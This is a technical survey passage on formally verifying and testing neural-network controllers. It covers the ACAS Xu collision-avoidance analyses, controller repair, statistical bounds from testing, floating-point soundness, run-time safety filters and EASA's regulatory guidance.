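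The method of Kranzlmüller and colleagues carries out verification at every iteration of training, although they describe it as eliminating the separate verification step. Each evaluation of the loss bounds the network over whole regions and splits them where necessary, as a verifier would, and the last evaluation is the proof. This proof applies only to the weights for which the algorithm computed a loss of zero. Plain gradient descent leaves those weights unchanged, because the gradient of the loss is also zero. An optimiser with momentum could still move them, so the software must save them before the next update.

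A second check by different software is still useful, because a programming mistake in the bounds would affect both the training and the proof. Training might even find weights that pass only because of the mistake, much as a planner can pick actions that look good only because of errors in a learned model. The second check also takes little computation compared with training, since it evaluates the conditions for only one network. The method trains only the certificate, for a system whose equations are already fixed, so someone still has to design the controller.

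### Repairing a controller that fails

If a trained controller fails verification, the engineer might block the action that leads directly to an unsafe state, but by then it can be too late to avoid one. A car travelling at 20 m/s that can brake at 5 m/s² needs 40 m to stop. Once it is 30 m from an obstacle at that speed, no action prevents the collision, so the repair must change what the controller does earlier. Retraining can change earlier actions, but it also changes the controller's behaviour in other situations and may introduce new failures.

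Kresse and colleagues developed ReachECO, which changes selected actions and leaves the rest of the controller exactly as it was. It works on controllers that divide the state space into finitely many cells and apply one fixed action in each. They used a type of network that engineers can train by gradient descent and then convert exactly into a digital logic circuit. The repair proceeds as follows:

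1. Compute reachable boxes step by step until one of them may lead to an unsafe state.
2. From that box, search for other actions that avoid the danger.
3. If none exists, go back one step and search again, now requiring safety for one step more.
4. Combine the corrections from all failures so that each cell still has a single action, preferring actions close to the original ones.
5. Resume the reachability calculation from the first step that the changes affect.

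If ReachECO shows during the search that no action available in a state avoids the danger, it also records that state and treats it as unsafe from then on.

Kresse and colleagues prove that any controller their repair procedure returns as certified is safe for the stated number of steps, or for unlimited time if the reachable boxes have stopped growing. They also prove that the procedure always ends, because the numbers of cells, alternative actions and steps are all finite, but it may end without finding a repair. Counterexample-guided training is not guaranteed to end. A version of the procedure that tries every action will find a repair if one exists that the same reachability calculation can certify, but this version is rarely practical because the number of possible action sequences grows so quickly.

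In a cruise-control task, a car must not hit a vehicle ahead that drives at constant speed. ReachECO certified all five trained controllers for unlimited time, and their average reward rose from 2,434 to 3,861. With the exact set of states from which a collision is unavoidable, verification and repair took about 2 seconds and changed 8.2% of the policy. Without that set, and with full braking as the only alternative action, ReachECO took about 19 seconds and changed 12.6%. A comparison method that alternated between verification and retraining also certified these controllers, but it took 25 seconds and changed 96.9% of the policy.

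Another comparison method, STLGym, was given only the definition of a collision and trained the controllers for a further 200,000 steps without a verifier. None of its controllers avoided collisions in every test. The STLGym controllers were ordinary ReLU networks, so the difference in results may come partly from the type of controller.

In a second driving task, Car2D, the original controller completed 1,000 simulated runs without entering an unsafe state, but the reachability calculation found a possible violation after three steps. ReachECO took 42 seconds to change the action in 39 cells and certify the new controller. The simulated runs had almost never visited several of those cells. The original controller may have had a rare fault there, or the over-approximation may have included unsafe states that the car could never reach. Kresse and colleagues could not tell which, but the proof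 for the repaired controller is valid in either case.

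## Testing compared with proof in the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks

The ACAS Xu networks allow a clearer comparison of testing with proof than the Car2D driving task, because the same two researchers ran 300 million random simulations of the networks and also searched systematically for collisions. They replayed the collisions this search found on the original networks and confirmed that the faults were real.

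### From a table to 45 networks

ACAS Xu advises an unmanned aircraft (the ownship) on how to turn to avoid another aircraft (the intruder). It chooses among five advisories: clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left, and strong right. Weak turns are at 1.5° per second and strong turns at 3° per second. The choice depends on the distance and direction to the intruder, its relative heading, the speeds of both aircraft, the time until they lose vertical separation, and the previous advisory.

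The designers computed a score for every advisory at each point on a grid of these seven quantities. Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018), in *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, report that the full table of scores took up hundreds of gigabytes. Removing grid points where the scores vary smoothly made the table 180 times smaller, but it still held 600 million scores at 120 million points and took up more than 2 GB. They estimate that a version smaller than 120 MB would fit on older certified aircraft computers.

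A network that approximates the scores closely can still choose the wrong advisory, because the two best scores are often nearly equal. When Julian and colleagues trained a network on ordinary squared error, it reproduced only 72% to 74% of the table's turn advisories. They raised this to 90–94% by increasing the penalty for underrating the best advisory or overrating any other. The network needed 2.4 MB, about a thousandth of the table's size. In millions of simulated encounters with sensor noise, it did better than the table on most measures of safety and efficiency. Julian and colleagues attribute this to the network's smooth output, whereas the table uses the nearest grid point. To save computing time, the final design uses 45 small networks, one for each combination of five previous advisories and nine values of the time to loss of vertical separation.

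### Properties of single networks

Engineers had tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but it could still give a wrong advisory for an input that those encounters didn't cover. *Reluplex* (2017) presents a verifier that searches for any input that violates a stated property, and applies it to ten properties of these networks. Two of the properties forbid advising "clear of conflict" when the intruder is directly ahead, and the verifier proved each for 42 networks. Another limits the score for "clear of conflict" when the intruder is distant and much slower. The verifier proved this property for 41 networks in a total of four and a half days, and timed out on the other four.

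A network could violate a property without being wrong if the property was too strict a guess at what the network should do. One property requires that "clear of conflict" never be the worst-rated advisory for a distant, slow intruder, and 35 networks violated it. The researchers later judged this acceptable because the networks strongly favour repeating the previous advisory.

These checks have since become a standard benchmark. *The Fourth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2023)* (2023) set a limit of 116 seconds for each of 186 checks on the 45 networks. Some of these checks had originally taken days.

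Proving all ten properties would not prove that the aircraft avoid each other. A network may always command a turn when the intruder is ahead, but the turn can come too late, or the next advisory can reverse it. Julian and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, call such properties sanity checks. They instead compute reachable sets for the closed loop of two simpler systems, HorizontalCAS and VerticalCAS, and prove both safe for limited ranges of turn rate and vertical acceleration. In HorizontalCAS, the two aircraft always fly at 200 and 185 ft/s.

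Clavière and colleagues analysed the closed loop of the ACAS Xu networks, with both aircraft at the same altitude and fixed speeds of 700 and 600 ft/s. The intruder started 8,000 ft away. After about 12 days of computation, they proved the system safe for 90.3% of the starting states. That share fell to around 75% where the intruder approached from the left or right. The analysis did not determine whether the system was safe from the remaining states.

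### Searching backwards from a collision

Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, examined the whole range of speeds, from 100 to 1,200 ft/s for the ownship and from 0 to 1,200 ft/s for the intruder. They assumed perfect sensors, constant speeds, an intruder that flies straight, and an ownship that follows each advisory immediately and exactly. A collision here means a near mid-air collision, in which the aircraft are less than 500 ft apart horizontally and have lost vertical separation. Every encounter starts outside the system's range of 60,760 ft.

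Their method adds a step that rounds the state before it reaches the network. All states in one rounding cell then produce the same input, so running the network once gives the advisory for the whole cell. The search works as follows:

1. Divide all collision states into cells, and choose one of the five advisories as the last one given before the collision.
2. Calculate where the aircraft must have been one second earlier if the ownship was following that advisory. For a fixed turn rate this calculation is exact.
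3. Divide these earlier states into rounding cells and run the networks on each. Discard any cell where the networks would have given a different advisory.
4. Repeat from the remaining cells. If none remain, that collision cannot happen. If a cell lies beyond 60,760 ft, the rounded system can go from a permitted start to a collision.
5. In that case, pick a starting state from the cell and simulate it with the original networks, without rounding. If the aircraft collide, the fault is real. If they don't, make the rounding finer and search again.

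Working backwards takes much less computation because the collision zone is small and step 3 discards many of the earlier states. The first attempt used cells 500 ft wide, with speeds in steps of 100 ft/s and headings in steps of 1.5°. This gave 1,267,200 combinations of collision cell, last advisory and type of vertical motion. For the original networks, the search usually found a collision in less than a minute.

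Many of the collisions involved a slow ownship and a fast intruder, so Bak and Tran limited the ownship's speed to between 1,000 and 1,200 ft/s. Using finer cells, the program proved the rounded system safe after checking 3.7 million cases in about 32 minutes on a machine with 128 virtual processors. When they lowered the minimum speed to 950 ft/s, they again found a case in which the aircraft collided under the original networks, with the ownship flying at 964.1 ft/s.

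The 32-minute proof covers only a controller that includes the rounding step. Without rounding, the networks might give a different advisory somewhere inside a cell. The method also checks the distance between the aircraft only once a second. Two aircraft flying straight at each other at 1,000 ft/s close 2,000 ft between checks, so they could cross the 1,000-foot-wide collision zone undetected. Bak and Tran note that established techniques could extend the analysis to continuous time. Clavière and colleagues covered the time between advisories, but only for one pair of speeds.

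With speeds fixed at the HorizontalCAS values, the backward search proved the rounded ACAS Xu networks safe in 60.6 seconds. Julian and Kochenderfer's analysis of the smaller HorizontalCAS networks took 227 processor-hours, but it also allowed the intruder to turn and the ownship's turn rate to vary, so the times are not directly comparable.

### What random simulation missed

Bak and Tran also simulated random encounters under the same ideal assumptions, drawing speeds and angles evenly from their full ranges. They ran 100 batches of 1.5 million encounters in level flight and another 100 batches in which the vertical separation shrank over time.

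| | Level flight | Changing altitude |
|---|---|---|
| Average unsafe cases per 1.5 million runs | 17.07 | 0.07 |
| Fastest ownship in an unsafe case, 150 million simulations | 452.3 ft/s | 343.0 ft/s |
| Fastest ownship in an unsafe case, backward search | 881.6 ft/s | 964.1 ft/s |

A single batch in level flight would almost certainly have exposed the problem, but about 93% of batches with changing altitude would have revealed no collisions. Simulation also made some unsafe speeds look safe. The ownship flew faster than 452.3 ft/s in roughly 100 million level-flight runs, and none ended in a collision. But the search found a collision at 881.6 ft/s, so an engineer relying on the simulations might have wrongly concluded that a minimum speed of 500 ft/s would make level flight safe. The slowest intruder in any unsafe level-flight simulation flew at 927.6 ft/s, but the search found a collision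 with an intruder flying at 390.1 ft/s.

Safety analysts often judge a collision-avoidance system by comparing the number of simulated collisions with and without it. That comparison can hide collisions that the system causes. If 100 encounters would end in collision without the system and 10 do with it, the risk has fallen by 90%, even if the system caused three of those 10 collisions.

Bak and Tran found a collision of this kind. The intruder approached from behind at 1,100 ft/s while the ownship flew at 114 ft/s. If both had flown straight, they would have passed more than 4,000 ft apart. But the networks commanded a long right turn that took the ownship back into the intruder's path, and the aircraft came within 254 ft of each other.

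### Causes of the collisions

Overfitting to noise or to a small sample is unlikely to explain these failures. The 45 networks have about 600,000 parameters (weights and constants) in total, and the table has 600 million scores, so there were about 1,000 training values for each parameter. The scores were calculated, so they contained no measurement noise. The networks had too little capacity to reproduce every advisory.

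Some collisions have other likely causes. In one, the ownship flew at 140 ft/s and the intruder at 1,113 ft/s. The networks commanded a turn as soon as the intruder came within range, but the aircraft still collided. Bak and Tran suggest adding a "do not turn" advisory or extending the range, which would probably require retraining on data from greater distances.

In another case, the networks switched from a weak left turn to a strong right turn a few seconds before the collision. At that moment, the direction to the intruder passed directly behind the ownship, where the angle jumps from −180° to 180°. Directions on either side of this jump are almost identical, but the network receives them as opposite ends of its input range. Bak and Tran consider the jump the likely cause. An engineer could avoid the jump by giving the network the sine and cosine of the angle, which change smoothly there.

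The collisions don't show that compression made the system less safe either, since Bak and Tran did not run the same encounters with the original table. They also tested an early prototype, so their results do not apply to the system the aviation industry later standardised. HorizontalCAS and VerticalCAS are even further from an operational system. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026), which uses both as a certification case, describes them as proofs of concept inspired by early prototypes.

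*Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (2026) proposes storing the lookup tables as diagrams that reach an advisory through a series of yes-or-no tests, so engineers may not need neural networks to save memory.

In later closed-loop work, *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (2024) aims to prove that networks for vertical collision avoidance are safe for unlimited time. It builds on an earlier proof that certain choices of manoeuvre are always safe, so the verifier only has to check that the network stays within those choices. As with the vancomycin controller, the verifier doesn't have to follow the physical system and the network together through many steps. The collision-avoidance results assume level flight.

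### What a clean test record establishes

Suppose a system fails in a fraction p of encounters. The chance that n independent test encounters all pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

If all n runs pass, the engineer can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n. For 1.5 million runs without a failure, that limit is two failures per million. The limit would have been correct for ACAS Xu with changing altitude, where the measured rate was about 0.05 per million, but it would have been wrong to conclude that the system had no failures.

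The same formula gives the number of runs needed to find a rare failure. At 0.07 failures per 1.5 million runs, it takes about 64 million runs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one. This figure is uncertain because an average of 0.07 over 100 batches means only seven unsafe cases in total. The true number could plausibly be between about 30 million and 160 million runs.

If a planned series of n tests produces one failure, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate rises to about 4.7/n, and with two failures to about 6.3/n. An engineer who repairs the controller after a failure has to start counting again with new encounters, because repeating the old ones would mostly show that the repair works on the cases it was designed for.

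These limits hold only if the test encounters come from the same distribution as those in service. In the level-flight simulations, about one run in 88,000 was unsafe. In every unsafe run, the ownship flew at 452.3 ft/s or slower and the intruder at 927.6 ft/s or faster, a combination that made up only about 7% of the runs. If an operator met only such encounters, this distribution shift would raise the unsafe rate to about one in 6,400, almost 14 times the rate in testing.

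*Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (2026) combines a distribution of this kind with formal verification. The engineer specifies how likely each input is, and the method computes lower and upper bounds on the probability that the network violates a property. On the ACAS Xu networks, it mostly gave tighter bounds than the existing tool ProbStar in similar time, while a branch-and-bound method timed out in every case. The bounds apply to one property of single networks, not to the probability of a collision, and they are only as realistic as the assumed distribution.

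### Guarantees from data used in the design

The 3/n rule applies to a finished controller and fresh tests. If the engineer has already used the runs to choose the controller, a clean record on those runs is weaker evidence. The scenario approach allows for this when the design problem is convex. It collects N independent runs, called scenarios, and finds the design that best satisfies its constraints on all of them. Samari and colleagues give a simple condition on the number of runs:

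N ≥ (2/ε) · [ln(1/β) + d],

where d is the number of quantities the engineer adjusts. With confidence 1 − β, the chance that a new run violates the constraints is then at most ε.

For ten adjustable quantities, a violation rate of 1% and 95% confidence, the condition requires 2,600 runs, and a more exact version requires about 1,600. A design fixed in advance would need only 300 runs without a violation for the same guarantee. The extra runs are needed because the ten quantities are fitted to the data. Greatly increasing the confidence, by lowering β from 0.05 to 10⁻¹⁰, only raises the requirement from 2,600 to 6,606 runs, but each tenfold reduction in the permitted violation rate takes ten times as many runs. As Samari and colleagues point out, the guarantee cannot exclude rare violations that may be critical.

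Neural-network training is usually not convex, so this version of the theorem does not normally apply. Rickard and colleagues' method for neural certificates replaces d with the number of trajectories that determined the result.

Conformal prediction puts a margin around a prediction without assuming that the predictor is accurate. Suppose a network forecasts an intruder's position 20 seconds ahead, and an engineer has 999 recorded encounters not used in its training. The engineer sorts the 999 forecast errors from smallest to largest and takes the 990th, which might be 800 ft. In a new encounter, the forecast will be within 800 ft of the true position with a probability of at least 99%. In general, with n recorded errors and a permitted failure rate of α, the margin is the error at rank (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. A collision-avoidance system could then add at least 800 ft to the distance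 it keeps between the ownship and the forecast position.

The argument requires the new encounter to be exchangeable with the recorded ones, meaning that every order of the encounters is equally likely. Successive seconds of one flight are not exchangeable, and new encounters are not exchangeable with the recorded ones if the intruder reacts to the extra distance. The 99% is also an average over all encounters and over the random choice of records. If fast intruders account for 1% of encounters, the margin could be too small in all of those and still meet the guarantee. Samari and colleagues mention variants whose guarantee holds, with a stated confidence, for the particular records the engineer collected.

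PAC-Bayes bounds do apply to neural networks and allow the engineer to use the same runs for training and for the guarantee. Before seeing the data, the engineer chooses a probability distribution P over controllers, for example by giving every weight a normal distribution. Training produces a new distribution Q, which might consist of the trained weights plus random noise. For n independent runs, the following holds with confidence 1 − δ:

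failure rate ≤ observed failure rate + √{[KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ)]/(2n)}.

The Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(Q‖P) measures how far training has moved Q from P, and it penalises training that fits the data through large changes. Both failure rates are averages over controllers drawn from Q, so the bound does not directly apply to the single network with the trained weights.

With 10,000 runs, a divergence of 50, 95% confidence and no observed failures, this formula gives an upper bound of 5.4% on the failure rate. A tighter version of the theorem gives 0.6%. If the engineer had another 10,000 runs for testing and all passed, the bound for the chosen controller would be 0.03%. PAC-Bayes bounds are therefore most useful when data are too scarce to set some aside for testing. Like the scenario approach, they assume that the training runs and the runs in service come from the same distribution.

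### Testing without a trustworthy plant model

Bak and Tran's proof depends on equations for how the aircraft move. Those equations are simple for aircraft turning at a constant rate, but Samari and colleagues observe that models of real systems are often missing, oversimplified or too complicated to use. A proof or simulation based on a wrong model may not apply to the real system.

Tests on the physical system avoid this because they include friction, sensor noise and delays whether or not anyone has modelled them. If 300 independent test flights under realistic conditions all succeed, the failure rate under those conditions is below 1% with 95% confidence. Julian and Kochenderfer can include pilot delay and sensor error in their reachable sets, but their proof then depends on the limits assumed for each. Flight tests can reveal that pilots respond more slowly than the engineers assumed.

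Physical tests are too slow and expensive to detect very rare failures. At one test flight an hour, day and night, 64 million flights would take about 7,300 years. Engineers therefore have to use a model to look for failures as rare as the ACAS Xu collisions involving changing altitude, and can use fewer flights to check whether the model predicts the aircraft's motion accurately.

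## What a proof leaves open, and what regulators ask for

Comparing a model's predictions with real flights tests one of the assumptions behind a safety proof. The proof also assumes that the property it proves covers every hazard, that the sensors measure the aircraft's state to within a known error, and that the aircraft's computer computes the same function that the verifier analyzed. If any of these assumptions is false, the aircraft may enter a state that the proof appears to rule out.

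### Errors in the plant model

Engineers who lack equations for a plant may have to fit its model to the same limited data that they use to train the controller. A proof that treats the fitted model as exact could then certify an unstable loop as stable. Engineers usually address this by bounding the model's error and proving the property for every plant within that bound.

Suppose that a plant follows

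dx/dt = θx + u

and nobody knows θ. With u = 0 and x = 0.1, an engineer measures a rate of change of 0.12, using a sensor whose error is at most 0.05. The true rate is therefore between 0.07 and 0.17, so θ is between 0.7 and 1.7. Under the controller u = −kx, the loop follows dx/dt = (θ − k)x, and V = x² falls for every possible θ only if k is above 1.7. The best estimate, θ = 1.2, would wrongly suggest that k = 1.5 is safe. The gap of 0.5 between the best estimate and the worst case is the margin that the proof needs.

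Repeating the measurement may not reduce this margin, because the sensor could have the same error every time. Measuring at x = 1 does reduce it, because the same sensor error then changes the estimate of θ by at most 0.05, and k only has to exceed the estimate by that much.

Hu, Liu and Wang (2026), in *Learning Neural Controllers for Nonlinear Systems from Data*, apply this idea to plants of the form dx/dt = A·Z(x, u). Z is a list of known functions, such as a pendulum's speed and the sine of its angle, and A holds the unknown coefficients. They fit A to noisy measurements, then train one network as the controller and another as the Lyapunov function V. Away from the resting state, V must be positive and satisfy

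2∇V · f̂ + α|∇V · Δ|² + |P · Z|²/α < 0.

Here f̂ is the fitted model, Δ is an upper bound on the total measurement noise, P is the matrix that converts measured rates into estimated coefficients, and α is a positive number that training adjusts along with the networks. The first term is twice the rate at which V changes under the fitted model. The other two terms are never negative, and their sum is at least the most that noise could add to the first. V therefore has to fall fast enough under the fitted model to outweigh them.

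In their pendulum example, every function in Z is zero at the resting state, so the model's error is also zero there. The engineer can therefore prove that the pendulum converges exactly to upright. With a constant error bound, the engineer could prove only that it ends up near upright.

The pendulum data consisted of 50 simulated measurements with noise of up to 0.01. A verifier proved the condition for the whole range of angles and speeds except a small ball around the resting state, where a separate argument uses a linear approximation. That argument needs an upper limit on the curvature of the loop's equations, and Hu and colleagues used the largest value among many sampled states. The true maximum could be higher, and the argument would fail if it were about four times the sampled value for the pendulum, or one and a half times for their magnetic-levitation example.

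Hu and colleagues report that more measurements make the proof's condition harder to satisfy, because their bound on the total noise grows with the number of measurements. They could still certify the pendulum with 1,000 measurements.

The bound on the model's error therefore depends on a limit on the noise and on knowing which functions belong in Z. If Z leaves out a function, the margin may not cover the error. In the one-variable example, suppose the real plant is dx/dt = 1.2x + x³ + u. At x = 0.1 the cubic term adds only 0.001, which the sensor cannot detect. With k = 1.8, the linear model is provably stable from every starting state, but the real loop follows dx/dt = −0.6x + x³ and diverges from any start where |x| is above about 0.77.

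If the plant model is a general neural network, there is no such list of functions, so the engineer has to use a slope limit and a dense grid of measurements instead.

### Hazards missing from the property

A verifier checks only the property that the engineer wrote down. A proof that the temperature stays below 60°C does not rule out a dangerous pressure, and if the plant model has no variable for pressure, the engineer cannot state a limit on it. Similarly, the vancomycin proof covers overdosing but not underdosing.

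The property being proved also specifies the permitted starting states and the time span. A proof that covers 20 seconds does not rule out a later accident, and a proof for starts near the centre of a runway does not apply to an aircraft that joins it at an angle.

No verifier can detect a missing requirement, so engineers have to look for hazards in other ways, such as studying past accidents. Testing the whole machine also helps, because an observer may notice dangerous behaviour that nobody thought to prohibit.

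### Wrong sensor readings

Lin, Pinto and Bansal (2025), in *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, study an aircraft that taxis along a runway at 5 m/s. A network estimates the aircraft's distance from the centreline, p, and its heading error, θ, from images taken by a camera on the wing. A simple formula then sets the turning rate:

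u = tan(−0.013p̂ − 0.44θ̂),

where the hats mark the network's estimates. The aircraft must stay within 10 m of the centreline.

A constant error in the estimated heading makes the aircraft settle to one side of the centreline. It stops turning when 0.013p + 0.44e = 0, where p is its offset from the centreline in metres and e is the heading error in radians, so the offset is about 34 m per radian of error. An error of 0.1 radians, or about 6°, leaves it 3.4 m from the centreline, and an error of 0.3 radians puts it off the runway.

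No practical formula describes all the images that the camera might take, so Lin and colleagues leave the image network out of the proof and assume only that its errors stay within fixed limits. They chose the limits from the network's errors on simulated runway images. They could prove that the aircraft stays on the runway for 20 seconds when the limits covered 99.68% of those errors, but the same controller was unsafe when the limits covered 99.7%.

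About one test error in 300 therefore exceeded the limits assumed in the proof. A single such error would hardly move an aircraft travelling at 5 m/s, and the proof may be too pessimistic because it allows for the worst permitted error at every moment. But the limits come from simulated images, and a real camera facing a low sun could produce large errors for several seconds, which would be another case of distribution shift, this time in the sensor data.

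Lin and colleagues also used the calculation to improve the controller. They repeated it for many pairs of the two constants in the formula and found some that were safe with the wider limits.

In a second example, a rover has to avoid obstacles in the dark. The team simulated 10,000 trajectories from each starting state on a grid, with random sensing errors, but the simulations missed many of the unsafe states that the worst-case calculation found. Random errors tend to cancel over time, whereas the most dangerous errors keep pushing the rover in the same direction.

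### Rounding on the real computer

Most verifiers treat a network as a function of real numbers, but the deployed network usually runs in floating-point arithmetic, which keeps a limited number of digits and rounds after each operation. Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025), in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, give an example with the SoftSign function, x/(|x| + 1), a common substitute for sigmoid functions, which are S-shaped and take more computation. In exact arithmetic its value never falls as x increases. In 32-bit arithmetic,

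SoftSign(15) = 0.9375

SoftSign(15.00000286) = 0.93749994.

The computer rounds the denominator because 32-bit numbers just above 16 are twice as far apart as those just below it. In the second line, the computer rounds the denominator up by a larger proportion than x has increased, so the result falls when it should rise slightly.

An error of this size rarely matters by itself. If a control loop shrinks the state's distance from its target by a fifth at each step, and rounding changes each action by at most r, the state ends up within 5r of the target. An engineer who can bound the rounding error can also include that bound in a safety proof as another margin.

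Some networks, however, amplify rounding errors. Suppose the last layer computes u = −0.6x by adding 1,000,000 and then subtracting it, which changes nothing in exact arithmetic. Near a million, 32-bit floating-point numbers are 0.0625 apart, so the computer rounds u to a multiple of 0.0625 and returns zero for any u within about 0.03 of zero. In the plant x(t+1) = 1.1x(t) + u(t), the state then grows by 10% a step whenever it is within about 0.05 of zero. A proof in exact arithmetic would show that the state converges to zero, but on the real computer it moves away from zero whenever it gets that close.

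The order of operations matters too. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) gives an example in which 64-bit arithmetic evaluates 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ as 0 but 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 as 1. Parallel processors may add numbers in a different order on each run. Szász and colleagues prove that a verifier can be sound for the ideal network and still be wrong about the deployed one. Verifying with more digits doesn't solve this, because the deployed network still rounds. They also built networks that behave differently on particular hardware or with a particular order of operations, and every verifier they tested was wrong about these networks. Ordinary training is unlikely to produce such a network, so the main concern is a malicious supplier.

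Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, measured how often rounding causes false certificates in image classifiers. A certificate is a guarantee that no change to an image below a given size will alter the network's answer. For three normally trained networks, he found false certificates only for changes of about two millionths or less, far below the 0.141 to 0.3 that people normally certify. He then added large constants to the MNIST network, which recognises handwritten digits, and cancelled them in the last layer, as in the example above. Its accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, but 24 of its 9,549 certificates at the usual size were now demonstrably false.

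Murray also presents a certifier that allows for rounding. It computes one bound on how much a small change to the input can alter the ideal network's output, and another on how far rounding can move the result. His theory covers ReLU but not smooth functions such as tanh, whose computation introduces additional rounding. These results concern classifiers. A control loop runs its network repeatedly, so rounding errors can build up if the loop does not damp them.

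Another approach is to verify the code that runs the network. Manino and colleagues tested eight general-purpose software verifiers on 912 such tasks, from single functions to networks with 170,000 parameters, using the tools' 2024 competition settings. On average, the tools gave a correct verdict on 11% of tasks and an incorrect one on 3%, so about one in five of their definite answers was wrong. The tools could not reliably check more than one layer at a time. An earlier, smaller set of tasks had led to large improvements in most of the tools, and the 912 tasks became part of the 2026 edition of the main annual software-verification competition.

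### Limits of scale in 2026

In their 2022 survey, Dawson and colleagues wrote that nobody could effectively verify a certificate network with more than about 100 neurons. Engineers can now verify larger networks, but how large depends on what they want to prove.

Manino and colleagues report that verifiers can handle networks with more than a million neurons for some properties that involve only the network. One such property is that small changes to a given image do not alter the network's answer, which the verifier has to check only in a small region around that image. A Lyapunov condition, by contrast, has to hold throughout the operating domain and also involves the plant's equations. The examples of Hu and colleagues have two or three state variables, and each network has a single hidden layer of 50 or 80 neurons. They leave the question of how much computation is needed for plants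 with more variables to future work.

The computing time for a grid rises quickly with the number of variables. Lin and colleagues used about 100 points per axis. For the taxiing aircraft, which had three state variables, each calculation took no more than two seconds. The rover needed a fourth axis for time, and bounding the network's output over the whole grid took about half an hour on a graphics processor. At the same rate, adding two more state variables would increase that time to about seven months.

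Methods that track sets of states as boxes or other simple shapes avoid the grid, but they lose precision as the time span grows. In a simplified rover task, the region that the set-based tool NNV marked as possibly unsafe was 1.9 to 3.2 times as large as the grid method's, and the ratio grew with the time span. The extra states may all be safe, but NNV cannot prove that they are.

Certificates avoid this loss of precision, but Kranzlmüller and colleagues tested theirs on at most nine state variables. Alavi and colleagues studied much larger systems, but these were monotone. Engineers cannot assume that either result extends to an ordinary nonlinear plant with dozens of variables.

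Faster computers will not remove these limits entirely. Checking common properties of a ReLU network is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. A verifier may therefore run out of time before reaching a decision, as the tools did on most of the code-verification tasks. The engineer can then shrink the operating domain, use a smaller network, accept statistical evidence or add protection that acts while the plant is running.

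### Safeguards while the plant runs

A run-time safeguard checks the controller's behaviour in the current situation, so it does not need a proof that the network is safe in every state. It still needs a reliable way to detect danger and a safe action to take.

The simplest kind is a monitor, which Dawson and colleagues describe for a Lyapunov or barrier function that nobody has fully verified. It computes how fast the function changes as the plant moves. If the rate violates the required condition, the certificate no longer guarantees safety and the plant should switch to a fail-safe mode. This helps only if the fail-safe mode still works from the state where the violation occurs.

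A safety filter corrects the network's action before it reaches the plant. Consider again the plant x(t+1) = 1.1x(t) + u(t), and suppose that the actuator can deliver at most 0.06 in either direction. As in the flat-network example, the plant can then recover only from states inside ±0.6. At each step, the filter therefore chooses the permitted action closest to the network's that satisfies

−0.6 ≤ 1.1x + u ≤ 0.6.

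If x = 0.58 and the network returns u = 0.02, the next state would be 0.658 and the plant could not be recovered. The filter replaces the action with −0.038, which brings the state to exactly 0.6, where the largest correction can still hold it. When the network's action meets the condition, the filter does not change it.

This filter fails if a disturbance pushes the state outwards from 0.6. With disturbances of up to 0.015 per step, the filter has to keep the state within 0.45, because the actuator can counteract both the drift and the disturbance only within that range. A filter with a limit of 1 would act too late. The engineer has to know the actuator's limits, the plant's equations and the size of the disturbances, so a filter relies on many of the same assumptions as a proof.

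A third option is to switch to a simpler backup controller. Yang, Zhan and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Case Study* with a simulation of a small wheeled robot. They trained a network with two hidden layers of 64 neurons on 100 demonstrations in an empty space, then put obstacles in the robot's way. The network receives only the robot's position and direction, so it has no way to avoid the obstacles.

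Every 0.2 seconds, a program calculated where the network could take the robot over the next ten steps. If this region overlapped an obstacle detected by the robot's laser scanner, a backup controller steered around it. The network resumed control once its predicted path was clear. This arrangement handled single and multiple obstacles, even though the training data contained none.

Looking 30 steps ahead instead of ten increased the backup controller's active time from 27% to 32% and lengthened the whole task from about 78 seconds to 89. Even a 15-step calculation took about 0.26 seconds, which is longer than the interval between checks.

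Yang and colleagues assume that the backup controller is safe and returns the robot to a state from which the network can continue, though they acknowledge that it might not. The switch also has to happen early enough. Suppose a car travels at 20 m/s, needs 40 m to stop, and is checked every 0.2 seconds. It covers 4 m between checks, so the backup must take over while at least 44 m remain.

Lin and colleagues used their calculation to decide when the rover needs better sensor data. In the dark, the possible error in each position coordinate grows by 0.1 m every second, and turning on the headlights resets it to zero but uses a lot of energy. For each state, they calculated how long the rover could safely drive without lights. The lights came on slightly earlier for a network than for the slower controller it imitated, because the network was less tolerant of errors.

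A safeguard that uses the same sensors as the network can fail at the same time as the network. If a shared thermometer reads 20°C too low, the network adds heat and the safeguard detects no violation. Giving the safeguard its own thermometer protects against this fault, but both readings could still be wrong if the thermometers share a power supply or a calibration error.

### What regulators and standards bodies ask for

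Aviation has the most detailed guidance on these problems. EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, sets out a process called learning assurance in the second issue of its concept paper on machine learning. A company seeking approval has to define the conditions in which the network will operate and show that its data represent them. It keeps separate data for training, validation and testing, estimates how well the network will generalise, and then checks that estimate on the test data. It also has to verify that the trained network responds acceptably to small changes and unusual conditions. After converting the network to the form that will run on the aircraft, the company has to verify it again, which addresses part of the numerical problem.

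The concept paper is guidance, not law. It covers two of EASA's levels of automation, in which the system assists people or works together with them, but not more autonomous systems.

EASA is preparing binding rules. In November 2025 it published a proposal, NPA 2025-07, which it describes as a set of detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation. *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025) reports that the proposal covers the same two levels and that a second proposal, planned for 2026, would apply the general framework to each area of aviation. In a paper for a conference in September 2026, EASA (2026) still listed NPA 2025-07 and a proposed third issue of the concept paper as parts of its approach.

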